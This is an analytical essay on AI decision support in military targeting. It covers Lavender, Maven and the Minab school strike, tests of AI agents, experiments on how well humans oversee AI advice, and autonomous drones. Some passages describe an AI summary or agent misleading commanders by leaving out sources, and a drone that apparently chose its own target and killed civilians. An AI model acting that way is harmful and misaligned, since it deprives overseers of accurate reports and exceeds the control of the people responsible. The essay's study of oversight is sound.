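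The law of armed conflict imposes three main duties on an attacker. Distinction limits attacks to military objectives, combatants, members of organised armed groups and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. The duty of precaution requires the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

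Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at West Point, defends the systems in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He argues that they can bring together intelligence an analyst would have missed and leave more time to study each target, so failing to use them might sometimes breach the duty of precaution. He thinks criticism of the 20-second review ignores the later steps in targeting. But Schmitt has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF used the systems and largely accepts the military's description of Lavender as a database that does not produce lists of targets. He finds reports that analysts accepted Lavender's output without further assessment "especially troubling". He also writes that a suspected fighter who is not in a firefight takes far more effort to verify than a rocket launcher.

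Wolf uses the reported use of Lavender as an example, without assuming that it happened. In his view, the duty to verify applies at every stage, including the choice of traits and threshold, so careful review at the end does not excuse earlier carelessness. He also accepts that commanders may weigh a precaution's military drawbacks, such as the additional militants missed with a higher threshold, against its benefit to civilians. The law does not specify an acceptable error rate. Sowemimo (2026) goes further and finds the existing legal framework structurally deficient for algorithmic targeting.

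The average accuracy of the whole list is a poor guide to whether attacking a particular person on it satisfies the rule of distinction. Schmitt describes the legal standard as reasonable grounds to believe that a person or object is a lawful target. A 10% error rate across a list does not provide those grounds for someone near the threshold, whose chance of being a militant may be much lower than 90%. Further evidence could provide them, but the reported check only established that the person was male.

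The reported practice looks weakest on the duty of precaution. One officer argued that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant, and that the army had to accept some mistakes. But a man asleep at home does not demand as fast a response as an incoming missile, and he will often be there the next night. If the army had checked who now used his phone, it would have lost the chance to make some strikes, but it would not have exposed its soldiers to an attack already under way. The officers also said that they sometimes checked again whether a target was at home before bombing, so further checks were feasible at least some of the time. Wolf adds that attacking people at home seems to maximise civilian harm, which conflicts with the separate duty to minimise it.

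A fixed limit cannot establish proportionality, because the military advantage varies by target. Killing a rocket specialist might justify harm that killing a guard would not. The IDF says it assesses every strike individually, which would answer this objection if officers did so in practice. But the officers said they approved strikes on junior militants under the general limit, regardless of each target's importance. They also described these targets as having little importance, which makes 15 or 20 deaths very hard to justify.

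The IDF's procedure could satisfy all three duties if it works as the IDF describes. A 20-second review like the one the officers described could not, and no earlier or later step in their account made up for that. The lawyers' disagreement is therefore partly about facts that the IDF could help settle by releasing its approval times, thresholds and rejection rates.

Responsibility for a mistake is also unclear. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) ask in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* whether programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders or their superiors should answer for it. The IDF's published procedure assigns duties to the analyst, the approving officer and the commander, but does not mention anyone who sets a score threshold.

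## Maven and the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Their staffs prepared for the war with the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. Maven, like Lavender, is an AI decision-support system, and a person approves each attack. Two of that day's missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab during school hours. Much of the debate about Maven since then has been about whether AI contributed to the mistake.

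### From sensor data to an approved target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and the system now covers much of the work of a targeting staff. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, an account of a Bloomberg News investigation.

Suppose a satellite photographs something on the Iranian coast that may be a missile launcher. Detection software marks the shape in the image. Maven combines this with other data about the site, such as intercepted signals and its entry in the military's intelligence database. An officer who finds the evidence convincing adds the site to a "workflow", a queue of potential targets for military leaders to consider. Maven helps rank the queue and can propose which aircraft or missile to use against each target. Planners and lawyers may review the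 proposal, and a commander approves or rejects it. If the commander approves, a crew carries out the strike.

Many targets, such as a naval base that analysts identified years ago, skip the first step, detection, because they are already in the database. Maven then starts from the old entry, so the result can only be as good as the work of the people responsible for updating it.

Only the final approval clearly has to come from a person. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that American law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process a military may use AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. These assurances cover the last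 step but leave open who checks earlier that a target identified as a launcher really is one.

The claims about saved time come from people who run or use the system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a video that Palantir posted in March that the same work had once taken "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. His figure does not measure savings in staff or hours. People familiar with the Pentagon's review of the Minab strike told Bloomberg that preparing a list of proposed targets in earlier conflicts could take hours, including judging whether each target suited the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped condense much of that work into minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

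Neither claim is a measured result. A proper test would give the same candidate targets to two staffs, one with Maven and one without, and compare their errors as well as their time, because a staff can also save time by checking less.

### What the language model did

Maven includes Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Lyngaas reports that sources familiar with American operations told CNN that tools like Claude had sifted data far faster than people could and flagged potential targets for commanders. A source who spoke to The Independent described a smaller role, in which Claude helps staff understand large numbers of intelligence reports faster and does not decide what to strike. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, cites a Washington Post report that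 the military was using Maven, with AI built in, to generate and prioritise targets.

These accounts are compatible, since software can flag a site without anyone having decided to attack it. But they differ on whether the model picks out targets or only summarises reports for an officer who does. None gives the number of targets that originated with software or the number that Claude flagged.

Even a model that only summarizes reports can affect a decision. Suppose it condenses twelve reports on a site into three sentences. Eleven describe a military compound, and the twelfth mentions children arriving every morning. A summary that leaves out the twelfth report could still be accurate in every sentence, and the officer reading it would have no reason to look for what was missing.

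### Reviewing a thousand targets a day

If a staff strikes 1,000 targets a day and reviews each one for ten minutes, the reviews take about 167 hours of work a day, which keeps about seven reviewers busy at all times. At 20 seconds each, which is how long Israeli officers said they spent on a name from Lavender, one person could review all 1,000 in less than six hours.

| Time per target | Total work for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on duty at all hours | People needed, in eight-hour shifts |
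|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | Less than one | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 7 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 42 | 125 |

The accounts of the strikes on Iran do not give the time American reviewers took. But the table shows how few people a longer review would need. Twenty-one people is very few for a force that can hit 1,000 targets in a day, so a staff shortage is a weak excuse for a review lasting seconds.

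In ten minutes, a reviewer can compare a database entry with a recent satellite image, but probably can't establish who uses a building. Reviewers also need the right skills. The Pentagon has specialists in civilian harm mitigation, who map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. Officials told Bloomberg that Hegseth had cut these staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. At ten minutes per target, one specialist could review 72 targets in twelve hours, compared with 720 for a team of ten.

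A staff can also review planned targets before the war starts. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets over 30 days would take about 33 hours of work a day, or roughly four people on eight-hour shifts. According to the officials, the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming assault in late February left much less than 30 days to finalise targets.

Speed had a military purpose, which was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Spreading the strikes over ten days would have given up the surprise. But surprise depends on striking the targets together, and a staff can check them more slowly beforehand. Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon under President Biden, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as haste in response to an attack. If time ran out, the staff could have struck the sites it had checked and left the others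 for the second day.

### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the rest of the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

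Officials told Bloomberg that some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The database continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. That entry went into Maven with those of other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the target, and the rules did not require one to. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles then hit the compound.

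NDTV also cites a New York Times report that officials had chosen targets from seven-year-old satellite images in which the school did not appear. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, since an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The officials may have used an older image, or they may have failed to recognise a school in one that showed the changes. Newer imagery would fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

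Counts of the dead differ. In early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down as 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Drop Site News reporters, who interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers, also counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg puts the total above 150, with at least 123 children.

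Other counts are higher. Common Dreams reported in March that at least 175 people had died, and Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children had. The prosecutor's figure is the most detailed and fits best with the later reporting, though it comes from an official of a country at war with the United States. The three additional children in Bloomberg's count may have been at the school without being pupils, but neither source explains the difference.

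President Trump at first suggested that Iran had hit the school. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have, and NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. The administration has not publicly accepted this finding.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, as an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The mission said the United States had failed in its duty of precaution, which lawyers also debated over Gaza, by not doing everything feasible to verify the target. The mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes in the conflict.

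The Pentagon opened its full investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By October, officials were saying the investigation had been nearly complete for months. But Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

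The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the investigation's final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days start only when the report is complete, and a Pentagon official said in October that the investigation was still going on.

### Whether AI contributed

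Nothing published so far establishes that AI mistook the school for a base or decided to attack, and The New Indian Express says so explicitly about the decision to attack. People had left the error in the database for years. NDTV's headline attributes the strike to an "AI kill chain", which goes further than what the officials quoted in the article said.

The officials blame the way people used the software. They told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's investigators had found several causes, including over-reliance on AI and outdated intelligence and imagery. Some staff at Central Command apparently expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about a target. If so, they may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the information had been checked.

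Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that nothing indicated its software had failed. Both accounts could be true. Two people familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often expect more than the contract promises. Palantir may be right about its contractual duties, but it is still dangerous for a staff to believe wrongly that a check exists.

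The finding about over-reliance comes second-hand from unnamed officials describing a report that nobody outside the government can read. These officials may also prefer a cause that spreads the blame. In their published remarks, they do not say whether anyone who handled the Minab target trusted Maven too much, or whether that person would otherwise have looked at a newer image.

Armed forces have made similar mistakes without such software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners got the location of their intended target wrong and the databases meant to protect the embassy still listed its old address. An older targeting process might also have approved the school as a target. But more people would have looked at the site for longer, and they might have caught the error. Deciding between these possibilities would require Maven's logs of where the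 site ranked, who opened its entry and what they saw.

Such logs may not always exist or contain enough information. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when reporters and campaigners pressed the United States about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly used AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether the military had used Maven to identify the school and whether a person had verified the target. The Pentagon declined to respond publicly while the investigation continued.

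The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, addressed the same problem at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. It heard five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, according to its notice for *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The strike in Minab supports that warning whether or not AI contributed, because a person's approval did not correct the entry. No one from the Pentagon or Palantir was on the witness list, so the hearing could not establish what the reviewers of that target had seen.

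### Using software to catch bad target data

Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help with this kind of error. Software could compare every proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. In its revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon also expects AI to check whether data from several platforms agree.

Minab is a good case for the proposal because the correct information existed. Analysts had noted the changes, and anyone could buy the images. A program that compared the main database with the 2019 notes might have flagged the mismatch, with little or no need for AI. The armed forces could also have connected the two systems.

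Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are out of date. An automated check catches eight of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. At an hour per target, reviewing only the flagged ones would take about 58 hours instead of 1,000, so seven or eight people could finish in a day. These numbers are invented, but the check would save a lot of time even if it were considerably less accurate.

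In this example, the check still misses two outdated targets. They may be more likely to be struck than before, because a reviewer who trusts the check has less reason to look at a target it hasn't flagged. Staff at Central Command reportedly made this mistake by trusting a check that did not exist, and the habit would be harder to resist with a real check that usually worked.

The check also has to use a source that does not contain the same error. Comparing a target list with the database that produced it will always show agreement. Public maps are more independent, but they can be wrong or years old, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. A discrepancy is therefore a reason to look again, and someone has to decide whether the target stays on the list during the review. Keeping it there until a reviewer removes it may make the flag useless on a busy night, while taking it off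 until a reviewer clears it may deny the commander a legitimate target for a few hours if the flag is false.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. One person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already identified some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many anomalies the function missed. The Pentagon could test this by planting outdated entries, including the school's old one, in a test list and counting how many the function and the reviewers together caught.

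### Agents that choose their own sources

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. An agent is a language model or similar system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each step itself and using tools such as database searches. Stanley said the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". The Pentagon also promised rigorous testing and oversight.

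Minab illustrates how an agent can influence a decision by choosing its sources. An agent asked about the site could query the main database, find an IRGC facility and stop there. Another could also check the 2019 notes and report that they conflict with the database. Both might present the commander with a tidy option and a list of supporting evidence, but the commander could not tell from the first agent's list that the notes existed. The display would also need to list the sources that the agent had access to but did not open.

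Richard and colleagues examined whether existing tests could support the kind of promise the Pentagon made. They reviewed 240 documented testing and evaluation practices and found that these depend on eight assumptions about the system being tested. They judged that AI agents weaken all eight.

One assumption is that repeated trials describe how a system behaves. A tester can measure how often a model gets a single answer right, but an agent uses each answer as the input for its next step. If an agent got each step right 98% of the time and every error carried through, it would complete five steps correctly about 90% of the time and twenty steps about 67%. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so the true figure could be better, but measuring it would require testing the whole sequence.

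Another assumption is that the system in the field is the same one the testers saw. An agent with a memory changes as it works, even if nobody updates its software. It may also gain new data sources or pass tasks to agents that did not exist during the test. Because agents pass work to each other quickly, an error can reach the commander's picture of the battle before anyone has time to notice it.

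Richard and colleagues conclude that the available evidence cannot support broad claims that such a system is safe, though it could support narrower ones if testing methods mature. For example, testers might show that an agent works acceptably on one kind of mission within a stated area, or measure how much its answers vary when it repeats a task. They also want test results to expire, so that an approval lapses unless someone retests the system, and they want a named person to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

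They worked from documents and expert interviews and did not test Agent Network or any other military system, so they cannot predict how often these agents will fail. Their argument does set a definite standard for the "rigorous testing" the Pentagon has promised.

### Russia's Svod

Russia is reportedly introducing a system called Svod, which combines data from sensors, drones, reconnaissance units and battlefield reports for commanders and troops at the front. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an analysis by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, cites the analyst Kateryna Bondar's view that Svod is less centralised than the networks the United States and its allies have tried to build. Military analysts trace the system partly to the war in Ukraine, where Russian officers often failed to make timely decisions in individual engagements.

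A less centralised system might handle an error like the one in Minab better, because a unit near the target may see that a building has changed use and doesn't have to wait for headquarters to correct a database. That advantage would largely disappear for a missile fired from hundreds of kilometres away. Units acting on their own could also misidentify targets without anyone at headquarters noticing a pattern. Project Ploughshares warns that responsibility becomes harder to trace when many connected units share the decisions, and that an enemy could feed false data into the network. Its account describes what Svod appears designed to do, but gives no figures for how well it works or how often Russian officers reject what it shows them.

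## Experiments on people who supervise military AI

Maven and the agents the Pentagon wants to add to its targeting work depend on people to catch the software's mistakes. Recent experiments have tested how well people do this, and most found less blind trust in machines than the Patriot shootdowns or the officers' accounts from Gaza would suggest. But in several of these experiments about half of the advice was wrong, which is probably a far higher share than a reviewer would see in service.

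### The aircraft test

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had to say whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The answer depended on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to look.

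Participants answered first, then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. These combinations made eight conditions, and a ninth had no advice.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so people probably switched in a little under half of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them. They switched more often for an AI adviser than for a human one when the adviser was still in testing, but less often when the adviser had been extensively tested.

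Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They see this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The rise is better supported than the final drop because few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

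Switching is also a poor measure of automation bias, because changing a wrong answer on good advice is sensible. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, compared with 2.5 expected from coin tosses, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. AI background seemed to help people who had done badly in practice. In that group, about half of the changes made on AI advice by people with little AI background corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

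### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When given AI advice in these rounds, cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. The advice was wrong in only about half of these cases, and for that half the modeled rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

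Even these rates make both groups look better than they were. If a participant's first answer was wrong, wrong advice matched it, so the participant had no reason to switch. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right and the public 52%. If their first answers in the test were equally accurate, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon about 11% of their right answers and the public about 35%.

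Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and call this algorithm aversion. This figure seems to include rounds in which the participant had already given the right answer. If cadets were right 77% of the time, correct advice would have contradicted them in about 60 of the 516 rounds, yet Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections. The 45% figure is therefore weak evidence that cadets distrust good advice.

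The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6% when it had not, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made little difference to either group. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

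West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and the researchers think this may explain the results. But the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets had also volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did. West Point could find out whether the teaching works by testing cadets before and after a course, or by giving the course to only half of them.

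### Serving personnel in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who carried out the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, also describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

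Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This differs from the aircraft test, in which the public followed an AI still in testing more readily than a human analyst in the same position. The stakes may explain the difference, because misidentifying a drawing of an aircraft harms nobody, while the Israeli participants were considering deaths. The Israeli finding concerns willingness to approve and does not show how many wrong targets participants would have caught, since an officer could trust software less than a colleague and still trust both too much.

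The result is also hard to reconcile with reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. If the reports were right, orders and pressure for targets could explain why officers in the war approved ones they would have questioned in an experiment. Shereshevsky himself warns against relying too much on a single study.

### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

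Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, had 81 Australian officer cadets play a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared and pulled out either a weapon or a harmless object, and the cadet had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried a label like those produced by image-recognition software, and the researchers had made some of the labels wrong.

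The labels had no statistically significant effect, even after the researchers blurred the clips for the last 27 cadets. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. They remained confident in their own decisions, including the wrong ones.

Ignoring the software protected the cadets from wrong labels but also deprived them of help from correct ones. One clip showed a man with an unusually shaped camera. When he wore military clothing and the video was clear, a cadet had only a 32% chance of holding fire, according to the study's model, and a correct label did not improve it. Blurring the video lowered the chance to 20%. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting, but this result does not fit that conclusion.

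The sample was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. In one set of blurred clips, the model's chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, but even that gap was not statistically significant.

### Speed in the DASH exercises

The US Air Force's DASH exercises (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) measured how much faster software can produce options. In mid-2025, DASH 2 brought Air Force operators, software companies and the service's own developers to Las Vegas for two weeks. Their task was to choose the best available weapon for a target, according to BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy in Battle Management*. DASH 3 followed in September and covered whole plans, including routes, fuel, timing and risk.

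| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the software | Under 10 seconds | Under one minute |
| Time for people | Not given | About 19 minutes |
| Number of options | 30 times as many as human-only teams | Not given |
| Quality of the software's options | About as accurate as people's | 97% usable, for the best software |
| Quality of people's options | About as accurate as the software's | 48% usable |

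The DASH 2 figures come from Air Force announcements, including those by Henley (2025) and Air Force Reserve Command. The DASH 3 figures come from Nellis Air Force Base. "Usable" here means what the Air Force calls viable and tactically valid.

The comparison favours the machines because it sets the best software's 97% against the 48% for people generally. The best human team might have scored well above 48%, and the worst software well below 97%. The two exercises also involved different tasks, so the software did not necessarily improve between them.

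The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System team led DASH 2, with partners including the 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit. The Air Force produced the scores itself and calls them initial. It is unclear who judged whether an option was usable, or whether the judges knew which options came from software. The problems, the scoring rules and the rejected options do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot repeat the scoring.

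In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to read 6,000, so software has to narrow them down first.

If 97% of 300 options are usable, nine are not. Officials acknowledged that the algorithms could still propose bad or nonsensical options, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The announced results don't include how many bad options the operators noticed. They support the claim that software can plan quickly, but not that people can supervise it at that speed.

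### What changes a reviewer's performance

People are worse at catching errors when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people followed bad advice significantly more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can therefore make each remaining error more likely to go unnoticed. The same effect may help explain the Australian result, because cadets who keep seeing wrong labels soon learn to ignore them.

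Time pressure probably has a similar effect. Project Ploughshares warns that it makes people more likely to trust a machine too much, and cites work by Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on a tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. In the aircraft test, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, which made it more reasonable to take advice. To measure the effect of time pressure, an experiment would have to change only the time limit.

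None of these experiments did much to test workload. Participants in the aircraft test and the Australian study made one decision at a time, with no radio to answer or other job to do. Kahn and colleagues cite a 20-person American unit that used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 support staff. If the comparison is fair, each person now oversees work that about a hundred people used to do.

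The evidence on explanations is mixed. Explanations made the Israeli personnel more willing to accept the software's recommendations, and the researchers report that they also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But greater acceptance helps only when the recommendations are right. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. Showing an officer the original image and its date may help more than a sentence explaining the software's confidence.

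The same review found that the best protection was to make people engage critically with the advice and check it independently. One way is to have reviewers form a view before they see the machine's advice. Everyone in the aircraft test did this, so the test cannot show how much it helps. But reviewers of a target list usually see a site only after a person or machine has proposed it. An experiment could show half of the reviewers an unlabelled image first and the other half the finished proposal, then compare how many errors each group catches.

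### Planting errors to test a human check

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that human review defeats much of the purpose of using AI if the reviewer repeats the AI's work, and may add little otherwise. The piece acknowledges that a quick look can still catch obvious mistakes. An armed force can measure how many mistakes a quick look catches.

Testers would take proposals whose correct answers they know, alter some to make them wrong, mix these with the rest, and count how many of the wrong ones reviewers stop before firing. Airport security services use a similar method, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

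The reviewers should have their usual screens, workload and time limits, and must not know which proposals are false. The test needs to run in an exercise, or with the weapons separately blocked from firing, so that nobody can fire at a planted target. An objection counts only if it comes early enough to stop the weapon. For example, if a missile launches after 12 seconds, an objection at 14 seconds counts as a miss.

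Testers also need to count the valid targets that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose that an exercise contains 1,000 proposals, of which 40 are planted errors, and that the testers run it with two time limits. These numbers are invented:

| | Two minutes each | 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors stopped, of 40 | 28 (70%) | 12 (30%) |
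| Valid targets stopped, of 960 | 48 (5%) | 192 (20%) |

With 20 seconds, the reviewers do only a little better than someone who rejects one proposal in five at random. Suppose that in service the software is wrong in 2% of its proposals, or 20 out of 1,000. The two-minute review would let six of those 20 through, and the 20-second review would let 14 through. If each strike on a wrong target killed five civilians, the shorter review would result in 40 more civilian deaths per 1,000 proposals.

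Even the two-minute review would reject 49 valid targets and stop 14 wrong ones. A commander who sees only that most rejections were mistaken may press reviewers to approve more, and they would then probably catch fewer errors. Giving rejected targets a second, slower check instead of dropping them would help.

Forty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If reviewers stop 28, their true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%. Planting more errors improves the estimate but makes errors more common, so the reviewers may become more alert than they would be in service. In the example, 4% of the proposals are wrong, twice the rate in service. To plant 40 errors at a rate of 1%, the testers would need 4,000 proposals, which would require a longer exercise or several exercises.

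The planted errors should also include some that are visible on the reviewer's screen, such as a playground in the image of a supposed barracks, and some that reviewers can find only by checking another database. If reviewers catch most of the visible errors but none of the others, more training will not help much, and the designers need to change what the screen shows.

A person can also fail to notice what the software left out, a risk that a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft test covered only wrong advice, not cases in which the system fails to raise an alert. Testers could measure this by removing a real threat or a safer option from the display and counting how often anyone asks about it.

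### From the laboratory to combat

Some differences between experiments and combat would make people perform worse in combat. The Australian cadets felt little urgency, and their experiment was too short to tire them, whereas Hawley's Patriot crews had to stay alert through hours when nothing happened. Participants in experiments also know that researchers are studying their decisions, which may make them more careful.

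Other differences have the opposite effect. A trained operator knows the equipment, the area and the enemy, and can ask a colleague, while most people in the aircraft test had only five practice rounds. Real consequences may also make an officer more cautious, as the Israeli results suggest.

Experiments on individuals also leave out the organisation around them. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting error comes from the organisation, not from operator bias. An officer who would reject a doubtful target in a laboratory might approve it when a superior is asking why the target list is short. Armed forces could recreate this pressure in an exercise by giving reviewers a demanding commander and a quota, then checking whether they still stop planted errors.

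A high score would not show how much force a military should use, either. Shereshevsky and his colleague Yuval Shany argue that software can supply so many lawful targets that armed forces lose a practical limit on destruction. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with a system that finds 50 in a day. Reviewers who rejected every unlawful target would still approve the rest, so a commander who wants fewer strikes has to limit their number separately.

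## Drones that choose targets without a link to an operator

A reviewer can stop a mistaken attack only while an order can still reach the weapon. In Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Some drones now carry software that can complete an attack without an operator. In July 2026, one that had apparently chosen its own target killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

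### Why jamming moves decisions into the drone

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. Jamming usually gets worse near the target, because the drone is moving away from its pilot and towards the enemy's jammers. The pilot may therefore lose the picture in the last few hundred metres, just as the target becomes clear enough to identify.

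Once the link fails, the drone can only land, turn back or continue the attack, depending on how it was programmed. Only continuing the attack is much use to the army that launched it.

Armies can also get around jamming while keeping a pilot in control. Russia was the first to make large-scale use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and in 2025 it began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. But a cable limits the drone's range and can snag, and a mesh network still transmits signals that an enemy can detect or jam. A drone with no link to its operator avoids these problems and doesn't reveal where the operator is.

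The software is also cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module from $150 and claims that it multiplies a drone's hit rate by two to five while raising the drone's cost by 10% to 20%. If those figures are right, each hit would cost at least 40% less.

Jamming is a better reason to automate steering than to automate the choice of target. A drone can navigate by comparing its camera images with stored images of the terrain, and still attack only what a person selected. As Outlook India points out, resistance to jamming alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon. A person can select a bridge as the target before launch, but a truck may have moved by the time the drone arrives. Either a person then has to find the truck over a working link, or the software has to find it without one.

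### Following one target or searching for any

With last-mile guidance, the operator finds a target in the drone's video and marks it. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. Hindustan Times reports that both sides now use this method routinely.

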